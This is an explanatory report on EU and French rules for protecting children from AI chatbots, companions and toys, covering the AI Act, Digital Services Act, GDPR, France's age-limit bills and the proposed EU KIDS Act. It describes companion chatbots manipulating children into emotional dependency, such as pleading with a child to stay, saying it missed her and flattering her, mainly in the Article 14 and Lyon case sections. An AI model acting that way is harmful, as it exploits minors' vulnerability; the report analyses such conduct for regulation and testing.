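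Another reason is that many regulators were not ready. Governments had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the new ban on sexual images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

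These delays matter less for the best-known chatbots. When the same company makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, only the Commission's AI Office supervises the chatbot. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities normally supervise AI toys and small firms' companion chatbots that run on another company's model. The regulators that were slowest to start are therefore responsible for the products most likely to escape attention.

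When the European Commission consulted governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change Article 5's list of bans, chiefly because they had no experience of using it. The Commission's conditions for proposing an addition are that the practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights in a way the list does not cover, and that other EU laws do not address the problem. Macron could reasonably argue that AI companions aimed at young children meet both conditions. But only new legislation can change Article 5, and a European Parliament committee asked in July 2026 for better enforcement of existing law as well as ethical standards for AI companions, according to the European Parliament's *Better rules enforcement for a safer social media and online environment* (2026).

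### The ban on AI-made sexual images

The EU extended Article 5 once in 2026. The Commission's 2025 guidelines had mentioned AI-made sexual abuse material among the serious harms to children. But its 2026 review found that Article 5 might not cover the systems that produce this material, according to a Portuguese government summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. By then the European Parliament and Council of the EU were already closing the gap through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act.

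The package adds two bans. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 directive defines it. The second ban applies regardless of consent and even if the child does not exist, since lawmakers meant to include wholly synthetic material. Police work and safety testing can be exempt.

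A company breaks these rules if it offers an image generator intended for such images, such as a "nudification" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A company that offers a general image generator also breaks them if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These might include cleaning the training data, filtering the pictures and acting on reports of misuse. The company is probably in breach if a teenager can defeat the filter every time by rewording a request, but probably not if someone has to rebuild the model to get the same result.

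People who use these systems break the ban only if they use them to make such images. The AI Act generally exempts private users, though the Commission argues that a crime never counts as purely personal activity. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate is still more likely to face ordinary criminal law than the AI Act.

The ban does not cover realistic pictures that are only partly nude and show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so a fake image of a schoolgirl in her underwear may fall outside it. Point (bb) relies on a definition limited to visual material and live performances, so it does not cover sexual conversations in text, such as those Sewell Setzer reportedly had with a chatbot. A regulator would have to pursue such conversations under the ban on exploiting a child's age.

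The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies had until then to bring their systems into line (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The maximum fine is the same as for the other practices banned under Article 5 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

This ban is the closest thing in EU law to what Macron asked for, because it prohibits a particular use of AI on the grounds that it harms children. It also passed quickly. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it, and that the Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026, nine months before it took effect. They had two advantages that they would not have with a ban on AI that creates emotional dependency. They could attach this ban to a package already under negotiation,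 and hardly anyone would defend the product it covers.

### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

The Digital Services Act of 2022 mainly governs services that carry other people's content, such as social networks and online marketplaces. Under Article 28, online platforms that are accessible to minors must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The article also forbids advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Article 25 prohibits "dark patterns", designs that trick or push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Small platforms are exempt from both articles.

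The law defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public. A child's private conversation with ChatGPT is not spread to the public, so Article 28 very probably does not apply to it.

A chatbot can still come under the law in other ways. A social network that builds one into its service has to deal with the risks. Some companion services let users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, and that part of the service is arguably a platform. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. Article 28 does not bind search engines, but stricter duties apply to any platform or search engine that the Commission designates as "very large". To qualify, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, the company must then assess the risks its service creates, including risks to minors and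 to people's mental well-being, and reduce them. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act provide for AI systems that qualify, and make these risk assessments the starting point for supervising such systems.

The Commission used this route in January 2026, when it opened a formal investigation under EU digital law into X, Elon Musk's social network, over the risks of building Grok into it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions the investigation as an example of the Commission's scrutiny of generative AI. The Commission could use this route because X is a very large platform. It could not have done so if Grok's image tool had been in a small stand-alone app, which is one reason the new ban in the AI Act was needed.

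The duty to protect mental well-being is close to Macron's test, but it covers only the largest services. It requires them to manage a risk but does not specify which features they must remove.

### The age of consent for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, sets the age at which children can consent on their own to an online service's use of their personal data. The default is 16, but each country may lower it to as low as 13, and France chose 15. Below that age, a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that one did.

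This rule applies only when a company relies on consent, though people often mistake it for a minimum age for using the service. The GDPR offers other legal grounds, such as needing the data to provide a service that the user signed up for. A chatbot company can therefore sometimes accept a 14-year-old in France without asking a parent. But if the teenager writes about her depression, that is sensitive health data, which the company usually needs explicit consent to process.

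Data protection is also the one area where a European regulator has forced a companion to stop. In February 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a popular AI companion, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it had no effective age check and gave children unsuitable answers. In 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million. It had to prove only that the company had no valid legal basis for processing the data, not that Replika had made any child ill. This is far easier than proving the four conditions of Article 5, though a companion could handle data lawfully and still be just as absorbing.

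### Toys

The current 2009 toy safety directive bans toys that endanger the safety or health of their users. Its detailed requirements cover hazards such as small parts, flames and toxic chemicals. Makers usually check their own toys and attach the CE mark, which declares that a toy meets EU rules. Authorities can take a dangerous toy off the market, but the directive has no test for what a toy might say.

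A new toy regulation, adopted in November 2025, requires every toymaker to consider children's mental health in its safety assessment. The bear's maker would have to consider before sale whether the bear's pleading might harm a child. But the regulation applies only from 1 August 2030, nearly four years after Macron's call.

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems could apply sooner. They require risk management, record-keeping and a conformity assessment before sale. For AI built into products such as toys, they start on 2 August 2028, according to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, from the Maltese data-protection authority (IDPC). The rules cover a component of a toy only if it has a safety role and the toy needs an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments also exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or helping the user, unless its failure would endanger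 health and safety. The bear's maker could argue that a storytelling chatbot is not a safety component. A regulator might answer that the chatbot endangers health and safety when it tells a child where to find knives.

Until then, Article 5 is the main AI-specific limit on talking toys, and it forbids only the worst of them. None of the rules below requires a general-purpose chatbot to pass an outside test before children can use it.

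| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | In force in early December 2026? | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Companies that offer the AI, and organisations that use it | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | Use ban |
| AI Act, exploitation | Exploiting a child's age in a way likely to cause significant harm | The same | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | Use ban |
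| AI Act, sexual images | AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images without consent | Companies that offer the AI, and those who use it for this purpose | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Use ban |
| Digital Services Act, minors | Profiled advertising to minors; requires a high level of safety | Online platforms open to minors, except small ones | Yes | Use ban on the advertising; otherwise a duty of care |
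| Digital Services Act, very large services | Requires yearly risk assessment and action on the risks | Designated platforms and search engines | Yes | None of the three |
| GDPR, age of consent | Relying on the consent of a child below 13 to 16, depending on the country | Online services that rely on consent | Yes | Closest to an age ban, but a parent can lift it |
| Toy safety directive | Toys that endanger safety or health | Makers, importers and sellers | Yes | Use ban, with checks mostly by the maker |
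| AI Act, high-risk systems in toys | Sale without a conformity assessment | Makers of the toys it covers | No, from August 2028 | Close to prior authorisation |
| New toy regulation | Sale without a safety assessment that includes mental health | Makers, importers and sellers | Adopted, applies from August 2030 | Close to prior authorisation, though makers do much of the checking |

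## France's plan to keep under-15s off social networks, and what one country can ban alone

France's parliament has voted twice for an age limit of 15 on social networks, in 2023 and in 2026, but neither limit has applied. The first conflicted with EU law and the second with the French constitution. A French ban on chatbots for children would face most of the same obstacles.

### From the 2023 law to the 2026 bill

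The 2023 law would have required social networks to get a parent's consent before opening an account for anyone under 15. The government never brought it into force. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Miller and Morin-Desailly, 2026) quotes the deputy Alexandre Portier as saying that the government had not notified the European Commission of the law, and that the law had turned out to be incompatible with EU law.

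Laure Miller, a deputy from Macron's party, tabled a new bill in November 2025. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and parliament on draft laws, examined it on 8 January 2026. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026) recommended banning under-15s only from networks judged dangerous and requiring a parent's permission for the others. France's health agency had taken a similar view in December. It wanted children to keep access to networks designed to protect their health, because these help them socialise.

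Macron preferred a simpler rule. In a video released on 24 January, he said he had asked the government to use an accelerated procedure so that the ban could start in September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Macron Pushes for Fast-Track Ban on Social Media for Children Under 15* (2026). "The brains of our children and our teenagers are not for sale," he said. Ten months later, he applied a similar test to AI.

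The National Assembly adopted the bill two days later, according to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protection des mineurs en ligne par le contrôle de l'âge* (2026). In late March, the Senate passed a different version, which followed the Conseil d'État's advice and included a blacklist of dangerous networks. Catherine Morin-Desailly, the senator in charge of the bill, had warned in her *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (2026) that a blanket ban might be unconstitutional and would bypass parents.

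### Three limits on a national ban

EU law restricts what France can do about a foreign online service in three ways:

1. An online service answers mainly to the EU country where it has its base. Meta, TikTok and Google run their European businesses from Ireland. Under the e-commerce directive of 2000, France can act against a particular Irish-based service to protect minors, but it normally has to ask Ireland to act first and inform the Commission. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between these three companies and Austria, that this exception does not allow general rules for a whole category of services.
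2. A government must send the Commission any draft rule aimed at online services and wait three months before adopting it. The wait grows to four months if the Commission issues a detailed opinion against the draft, and can grow to twelve if the draft overlaps with a proposed EU law. If a government skips this step, courts must refuse to enforce the rule.
3. An EU regulation can settle a subject completely, which leaves national parliaments no room for stricter rules. The Digital Services Act largely does this for platforms' duties towards minors, and the Commission itself supervises the biggest platforms.

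France could therefore set a minimum age but could not order Instagram to enforce it. The drafters got around this by placing the ban on children. The law would forbid under-15s to use social networks, with no penalty for those who did. The Digital Services Act already required platforms to keep minors safe, and the Commission had accepted a national age limit as a reason to check ages in its summer 2025 guidelines. The Commission could then fine a platform that ignored the French limit.

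Morin-Desailly called this a legal trick ("astuce juridique") and admitted that the text had fairly little legal force. She also suspected that the Commission would be in no hurry to punish platforms until its own rules were ready.

### What the Commission objected to, and what France cut

France notified the Commission of the Senate's version in April. On 6 July, RTL's *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux avant 15 ans* (2026) reported that the Commission thought parts of it encroached on the Digital Services Act. Clubic's *Bruxelles retoque la loi sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) reported that the text was "not fully compatible" with EU law and that parliament had to revise it before final adoption, with a deadline of 10 August.

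The formal objection was narrower than those reports suggest. According to Morin-Desailly, the Commission objected only to the powers that the bill gave Arcom, the French media regulator, because it considered them redundant. It made only "observations", a milder form of comment, on the blacklist. When the French negotiators asked what was wrong with the list, the Commission's representative mentioned a risk but did not give the exact legal reason. Morin-Desailly concluded that the Commission wanted to propose its own law soon and did not want detailed national systems in its way.

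The joint committee of deputies and senators removed the blacklist anyway on 20 July and went back to a blanket ban. Its chair, Senator Laurent Lafon, said the text faced two legal risks, one European and one constitutional, and the government and the Assembly wanted to deal with the European one first to avoid further delay. The committee thus knowingly accepted a greater risk under the French constitution to reduce the risk under EU law.

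Both chambers approved the compromise the next day, the Senate by 243 votes to 2 and the Assembly by 279 to 81 (Loupia, 2026, *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans*). A government without a majority can evidently find votes for protecting children online. But on 29 July, Meineck (2026) reported in *EU-Kommission bremst Macron* that the Commission insisted single member states could not currently oblige platforms such as TikTok to check ages. He thought this might leave the national bans with no practical effect.

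### The Constitutional Council's ruling

Deputies from the left-wing party La France Insoumise and the Socialist group challenged the ban before the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before the president signs it. The government defended the ban in its *Observations du Gouvernement* (2026) of 5 August and still planned to apply it in two stages, on 1 September 2026 and 1 January 2027.

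On 14 August the Council struck the ban down. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026) accepts that parliament may limit children's access to social networks to protect them from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud. But access to online services is part of freedom of expression, so any limit has to be necessary, suited to its purpose and proportionate. The judges found three faults:

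- The ban covered any platform where users can connect, communicate and share content, whatever its features, dangers or safeguards. Online encyclopedias were exempt, but hobby forums, messaging apps and games with strong social features were not. The ban could therefore apply to services that nobody had shown to be dangerous.
- Parents had no way to lift or relax the ban. It took no account of a particular child's maturity or family situation.
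- Everyone, including adults, would have had to prove their age, and parliament had set no conditions or limits on how. This violated the right to privacy.

The Senate's blacklist would have corrected much of the first fault, and its rule on parental permission would have helped with the second. The third would have remained, because a network can't identify 14-year-olds without checking everyone's age.

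### The September draft and its status in December

Macron sent the Commission a new draft on 14 September. It would let teenagers aged 13 to 15 use social networks with a parent's permission, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. The draft covers platforms likely to endanger minors' physical, mental or moral safety, and its examples of worrying features include infinite scrolling and recommended posts from accounts the child doesn't follow. Educational and scientific platforms are exempt. A platform that follows the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors would count as safe by design.

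These changes answer the judges' first two objections quite well. They make the third harder to answer, because a network that needs a parent's permission must also check that the adult giving it is the child's parent.

The Senate unanimously adopted Morin-Desailly's bill on children and screens in December 2025, but the government did not take it up. She complained that France had lost time by not starting from the Senate's text (Carbonnet, 2026, *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans*).

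Three days after France sent the draft, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would set age rules for the whole EU. On 29 October it imposed a one-year block on Austria's planned ban for under-14s. A spokesman called the delay "absolutely necessary" to avoid fragmenting the single market, according to News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot vorerst auf Eis gelegt* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU hits pause on country-level social media bans for children* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted no more national bans before an EU law.

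Accounts differ on whether this freeze affects France. Loupia (2026), in *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs*, wrote that nothing guaranteed an exemption for Macron's law. But InternetUA's *ЗМІ* (2026), relaying a report by the German agency dpa, says that France, Italy and Greece may go ahead because they submitted their drafts early enough. The second account is probably right, since it comes from the Commission and its reason fits the dates. Permission to go ahead would not mean that the Commission had approved the text.

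In early December 2026, no French law kept under-15s off social networks. The ordinary three-month wait for the September draft ran until mid-December. On 3 December the government was still trying to relaunch the ban, according to Bador-Fritche's *Protection des mineurs en ligne* (2026). By then, the Senate's European affairs committee had adopted a draft resolution by Morin-Desailly and another senator, Pierre Ouzoulias. It calls for graduated European rules and for platforms to build safety into their services, instead of relying on a single age limit.

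### How age checks work

A website can verify a user's age from a document or estimate it from other signs, such as a face. Miller told the joint committee that the Commission had rejected estimation, which Australia uses, in favour of verification through an identity document and a trusted third party. A privacy-protecting version works roughly like this:

1. The user shows an identity card to an independent provider, usually through a phone app.
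2. The provider checks the card and puts a signed digital token on the phone. The token confirms that the holder is over 15 but contains no name or date of birth.
3. When the user opens an account, the network asks for proof of age and the phone sends the token.
4. The network checks the signature. It doesn't learn who the user is, and the provider doesn't learn which network the user joined.

This method can verify a document very accurately but does little to establish who is using the phone. A 13-year-old can borrow an older brother's token. Some 15-year-olds also have no identity card, which is not compulsory in France, and would need another way to prove their age.

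Age estimation needs no document but makes far more mistakes. When the American standards institute NIST tested six programs on visa photographs in 2024, even the best was wrong by about three years on average. A network can catch more underage children by setting the minimum estimated age well above the legal age, but this also shuts out more people who are old enough. The figures below are for an imaginary program, considerably more accurate than those NIST tested, whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years.

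| Estimated age needed to pass | 14-year-olds who get in | 16-year-olds shut out | 20-year-olds shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 18 | 2% | 84% | 16% |

With the higher pass mark, most 16-year-olds would still have to show an identity document. Age estimation therefore lets adults in their thirties avoid this, but helps teenagers just above the age limit much less.

Both methods put users' privacy at risk. A face scan is sensitive data even if the company deletes it straight away, and a provider that keeps copies of identity cards is an attractive target for hackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from an outside company that handled its age appeals. Tokens reduce this risk only if the provider deletes its copy of the document. A French law could require this deletion, which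 is the kind of safeguard the Constitutional Council found missing in August.

Children can also avoid the check. Louis Boyard, a deputy from La France Insoumise, told the joint committee that young Australians wore make-up to look older and used virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. The Socialist deputy Arthur Delaporte said that two-thirds of users there got round the law, but did not explain how anyone had measured this. Miller replied that the switch to verification would stop make-up from working, and that a blanket ban would stop children from moving to networks missing from a blacklist. Neither change does much about virtual private networks or borrowed identities. Boyard also feared that children would move to substitute networks where predators would look for them.

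A partly effective age check can still be worthwhile. Many 11-year-olds will not bother to get round it, and parents may find it easier to refuse an account when the law also forbids it. But the children most attached to a service have the strongest reason to evade the check, and they are often the ones a government most wants to protect.

### Does the plan cover chatbots?

The plan leaves out nearly all AI services. The July law applied to platforms where users communicate with each other, and a private conversation with ChatGPT involves no other user. The September draft has a broader test of risk but still applies only to online platforms. Like the Digital Services Act's rules for platforms, it very probably leaves ChatGPT out but might cover companion services where users publish characters or chat in groups. The plan would keep children from using a chatbot inside Instagram only to the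 extent that it kept them off Instagram, and they could open a separate chatbot app instead.

Companies can go further than the plan on their own. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in January that Meta was suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's date of birth and those Meta suspected, based on its software, of lying about their age. These users kept access to Meta's general AI assistant, so the suspension was closer to a ban on one use of AI than to a ban on AI for an age group.

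If France wanted a law on chatbots, the August ruling would favour the kind of ban that Macron most plausibly meant in November. A ban on chatbots that pose as a child's friend, for example, would target a feature and its danger, which the judges found the social media ban did not do. If the chatbot ban applied to all ages, nobody would have to prove their age. An age limit for every chatbot would probably fail for the same reasons as the social media ban. The government could argue that a private conversation with a machine deserves less protection than a public forum, but that would not answer the objection about privacy.

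European law would still obstruct even a well-drafted use ban. OpenAI serves its European users through an Irish company, so a general French rule might at most bind Mistral, the French AI company, but not ChatGPT. The AI Act's limits on additional national rules would also apply.

The freeze could also delay a French chatbot bill. According to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026), the Commission's spokesman said the freeze applied to "any draft national laws overlapping with the future harmonized rules", and the EU KIDS Act would cover chatbots. France's draft on social networks reached Brussels three days before the Act was proposed, but a chatbot bill would arrive after it. Even if Macron had notified Brussels of one on the day of his interview, a twelve-month freeze would have lasted until November 2027, six months after he leaves office.

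| Measure | Could France do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Keep chatbots out of state schools | Yes |
| Punish people who make sexual deepfakes of children | Yes, through criminal law |
| Take one dangerous AI toy or companion off the French market | Yes, provisionally, if other EU countries and the Commission do not object |
| Forbid under-15s to use chatbots, with no penalty | Perhaps, but it would face the freeze and the objections of the Constitutional Council |
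| Make ChatGPT check its users' ages | Very probably not |
| Ban a design feature in all chatbots | Very probably not, without a change in EU law |
| Require approval before a chatbot goes on sale | No, without a change in EU law |

Even the measures France controls can be hard to carry out. Macron announced a ban on phones in high schools along with the social media ban, but Boyard told the joint committee that the existing phone ban for younger pupils worked in only 15% of lower secondary schools.

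If France acts alone, its most promising route is to act against one product at a time. A French authority with good evidence that a particular AI toy or companion endangers children can act without a new law. But it would have to prove its case again for each product, and it would have to leave ChatGPT to the Commission's AI Office.

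## The EU KIDS Act proposed in September 2026

Before Macron's interview, the European Commission had already proposed an EU-wide rule against chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, as part of the EU KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy) of 17 September 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the launch that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is milder than her statement, as it would let companies keep offering AI companions to children without the features most likely to create dependency.

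### Ages and access

The European Parliament had asked for an age limit on AI companions a year earlier, in votes that did not bind the Commission. In October 2025 its internal market committee voted 32 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 unless parents agreed, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The full Parliament then adopted a resolution on minors online with 483 votes in favour, according to its *Protection of minors online* (2025).

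In July 2026, a report ordered by the Commission recommended that under-13s have no unsupervised access to social media and other digital services, including AI companions, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). France wanted a higher limit of 15. Stanciuc's *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (2026) reported that both ages were still under consideration three days before the launch. TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids*, citing Reuters, described a draft that would also have restricted chatbots for under-15s.

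The Commission ended up using both ages, but only for social networks and video-sharing services that present certain risks. Chatbots have a looser rule:

| Age | Social networks and video sharing | Chatbots and AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account; parents can open some child-friendly video services | Access through tools that parents control |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini-account" set up by a parent, with an hour a day at most | No equivalent account limit, but safety rules apply |
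| 15 to 17 | Own account, with safety rules | Safety rules apply |
| 18 and over | Safety rules end once the service has established the user's age | The same |

A 13-year-old would therefore get one supervised hour a day on Instagram but could talk to an AI companion all evening. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) accepts that the two kinds of service may need different safeguards, but wants evidence to justify treating them differently. She draws on a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, which YouGov conducted in June 2026 for the think tank interface.

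The survey gives little evidence that companions are the safer product. Among teenagers who used them, 59% said they spent more time on them than they wanted, compared with 57% for AI built into social media and 45% for general chatbots. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, though Galissaire notes that this may be because unhappy teenagers are more likely to look for a companion.

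The rule for under-13s also depends on parents knowing how their children use AI. In the survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents of children that age thought their child did. About one in six of these children regularly used an AI companion, although most such services already exclude under-13s in their terms. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use of AI. A parental tool would make parents more aware if the chatbot could not start without it, but if a child can bypass it by entering a false birth year, it will mostly protect children whose parents were already paying attention.

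### The duty to prove that a service is safe

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the launch, "Our KIDS Act is reversing the burden of proof." The reversal has several parts, some of which may not apply to chatbots.

The safety rules protect everyone by default. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that a provider may lift them for a user only after establishing that the user is over 18. The rules apply to social media, chatbots, online games and app stores, and cover addictive design, recommendations, contact with strangers, spending and parental tools. For social networks and video platforms, Article 9 explicitly targets designs such as autoplay, endless feeds and rewards that users lose by staying away.

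The largest platforms would also have to send the Commission a compliance plan and submit every new product to an independent auditor, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The Commission could order changes based on the auditor's report. Investigations would have to finish within 90 days, fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, and the platforms would pay a fee towards the cost of supervision.

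Auditing is the part of the proposal closest to prior authorisation, because an outsider would examine the product. But an auditor only writes a report and can't keep the product off the market, as a licensing authority can. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms choose and pay their own auditors, which would be a weakness here too.

LaCasse describes the plans and audits as duties of "very large online platforms". That category would include a social network with 45 million monthly users in the EU and a chatbot inside it, but not a separate companion app with 300,000 users, even if all of them were children.

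Supervision would follow a similar split. The authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act would oversee social networks, video services, gaming platforms and app stores, while chatbots and companions would fall under the AI Act's system. The Commission would avoid creating a new agency, but small companion apps would be supervised by national authorities, many of which started work on the AI Act late.

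### What Article 14 would require of chatbots

Article 14 covers "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots", which would include products like ChatGPT. According to Roeingh, the definitions are broad and it is hard to predict which one a product will fall under, but this matters little because the same duties apply to both. It matters much more whether a product falls under either definition at all, which is unclear for a language-learning app with a character that talks to the user.

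The main duty, in Article 14(1)(a), requires providers to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate relationships between people in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator would have to show that a chatbot simulates a relationship and that the way it does so is likely to make minors dependent. It would not have to show that any child had been harmed. Nor would it have to show that the dependency would cause significant harm, as it must under the AI Act's existing ban on exploiting a child's age.

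Some features are much easier to judge under this test than others:

| What the chatbot does | Would Article 14(1)(a) forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Seems hurt when the child leaves, or begs her to stay | Very probably |
| Presents itself as irreplaceable, or talks her out of seeing friends | Very probably |
| Plays her boyfriend or girlfriend | Very probably |
| Messages her first to say that it missed her | Probably |
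| Agrees with everything she says | Unclear, because it can flatter her without posing as a friend |
| Comforts her when she is sad | Probably not, unless it also discourages her from turning to people |
| Has a name, a face and a cheerful voice | Probably not on their own |

Roeingh points out that a chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one, just by being empathetic, agreeable and humanlike, and that this manner can come from training. Article 14 does not expressly address training. This may matter little, since a provider has to avoid the behaviour whatever its source. But a small company that rents its model can't retrain it, so it can only change the model's instructions, filter its answers or rent a different one.

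#### Memory

Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot could not by default use what it learned from a minor in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The Commission reasons that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion chatbot that asks a child how yesterday's maths test went feels like someone who knows them, which is a large part of its appeal.

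The rule is easy to check. An examiner can tell the chatbot her dog's name one day and ask for it the next. But the rule also makes a maths tutor worse, because the tutor forgets every evening that a pupil struggles with fractions, even though nobody becomes attached to a record of wrong answers. A better rule might allow memory for schoolwork and forbid it for feelings and relationships, but companies would then have to classify each remark, and some remarks, such as "I cried over my fractions", fit both categories.

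The rule's effect would depend on two details. Turning memory off "by default" would achieve very little if a 13-year-old could switch it back on herself. And if an "earlier interaction" means an earlier chat, a company could keep one chat open for six months and remember all of it.

The safety exception is necessary. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday, a chatbot with no record of it may treat his question about painkillers on Tuesday as routine. But to keep that record, the company must store some of the most sensitive information a child can disclose. It could limit the damage by saving only a warning that he may be at risk, storing it separately from the rest of the conversation, and using it only to make the chatbot more careful.

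#### Chatbots inside other services

Article 14 also covers chatbots inside social networks, video services and games. These chatbots must not start automatically or appear prominently, the service must not encourage minors to use them, and opting out must be easy. In the YouGov survey, 23% of French 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI inside social media, more than used companions, and many presumably did not seek it out. These rules may be the most effective part of the article for younger children, because a regulator can check compliance by opening the app.

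### How to test for a harm that takes months

Providers would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards. They can test for dangerous instructions in an afternoon, but emotional dependency is much harder to test for because it builds up slowly.

The tester first has to decide what to measure. Time is a poor measure because a girl who spends an hour a night practising Spanish with a chatbot may be getting what she wants from it. Better signs are that a child has tried to stop and failed, gives up sleep or friends for the chatbot, or is distressed when it is unavailable.

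Before launch, a company can simulate months of conversation by having a second AI model play a lonely 13-year-old over 90 scripted days. A classmate invites her to a party on day 12, she quarrels with her mother on day 30, and there is another party on day 80. She says goodnight every evening. The company runs the script a thousand times and counts how often the chatbot encourages her to go to each party. If it does so in 95% of runs on day 12 but only 60% on day 80, it has become less likely to encourage her to see other people, a change that no single message would have revealed. Running the script again with memory switched off would show whether memory is responsible.

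Such a test takes a computer hours or days, and a small company can afford it. But the simulated girl cannot become dependent, so the test measures only how the chatbot behaves. Someone still has to show that this behaviour makes real children dependent.

For that, a company needs a trial that switches off the suspect feature for a random half of the teenagers. After three to six months it asks everyone to do without the app for a week and records how they cope. The number of teenagers it needs depends on how small an effect it wants to detect. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

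n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share of dependent users across the two groups and d is the difference between them. With that many, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Suppose that 10% become dependent without the feature and 15% with it. Then p is 0.125, d is 0.05, and each group needs about 700 teenagers. If the feature raises the share only from 10% to 11%, each group needs about 15,000. In an app with a million young users, that one point would still mean 10,000 more dependent children.

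OpenAI could manage a trial of 1,400 teenagers, but a company with twelve employees probably could not. Any company would find it hard to run a trial of 30,000 before launch. Small effects will therefore be detected only after release, if at all.

After release, the company can introduce a feature to some users a few months before others and compare the two groups. Useful warning signs include conversations after midnight, users who say goodbye and return within minutes, and users who delete the app and reinstall it the same week. A short questionnaire can help distinguish dependent users from those who are just enthusiastic.

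However, a product manager may well report the same figures as a commercial success, since they show users coming back within minutes of leaving. This is a strong reason to have someone outside the company check the results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supports the proposal in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) and wants its protections to be clearly defined and "independently verified".

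### A companion app in Lyon

In an invented case, Inès, a 13-year-old in Lyon, uses a companion app made by a Berlin company with 40 employees. The company rents its model from a larger firm. Inès entered a false year of birth when she signed up. Her companion, Léo, remembers everything she tells him, messages her at ten each night to say he has missed her, and asks her to stay when she says goodnight. She has started going to bed after midnight.

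Under the law as of December 2026, most of this is probably legal. The app must make clear that Léo is AI, and the company may need a parent's agreement to use her data. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes stand-alone chatbots as a grey area under the Digital Services Act. 5Rights' *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* covers the AI Act's ban on exploiting a child's age, but a few weeks of short nights might not count as significant harm under that ban.

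The KIDS Act would change a good deal:

- The company would have to treat Inès as a minor unless it had established that she was an adult, and the year of birth she typed in would hardly be enough.
- It would have to stop Léo from pleading with her and very probably from telling her that he missed her, whether or not her sleep had suffered.
- Léo would forget their earlier conversations by default, unless her safety required him to remember.
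- Before launching the app, the company would have to assess the risk of dependency.

Her parents would not have to approve the app, since the requirement for parental tools stops at 13, but they would have to open it for her 12-year-old brother. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from monitoring risks after launch, so the company would not have to check whether Inès was still talking to a more restrained Léo at one in the morning. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, but a company that size can have a very large number of users.

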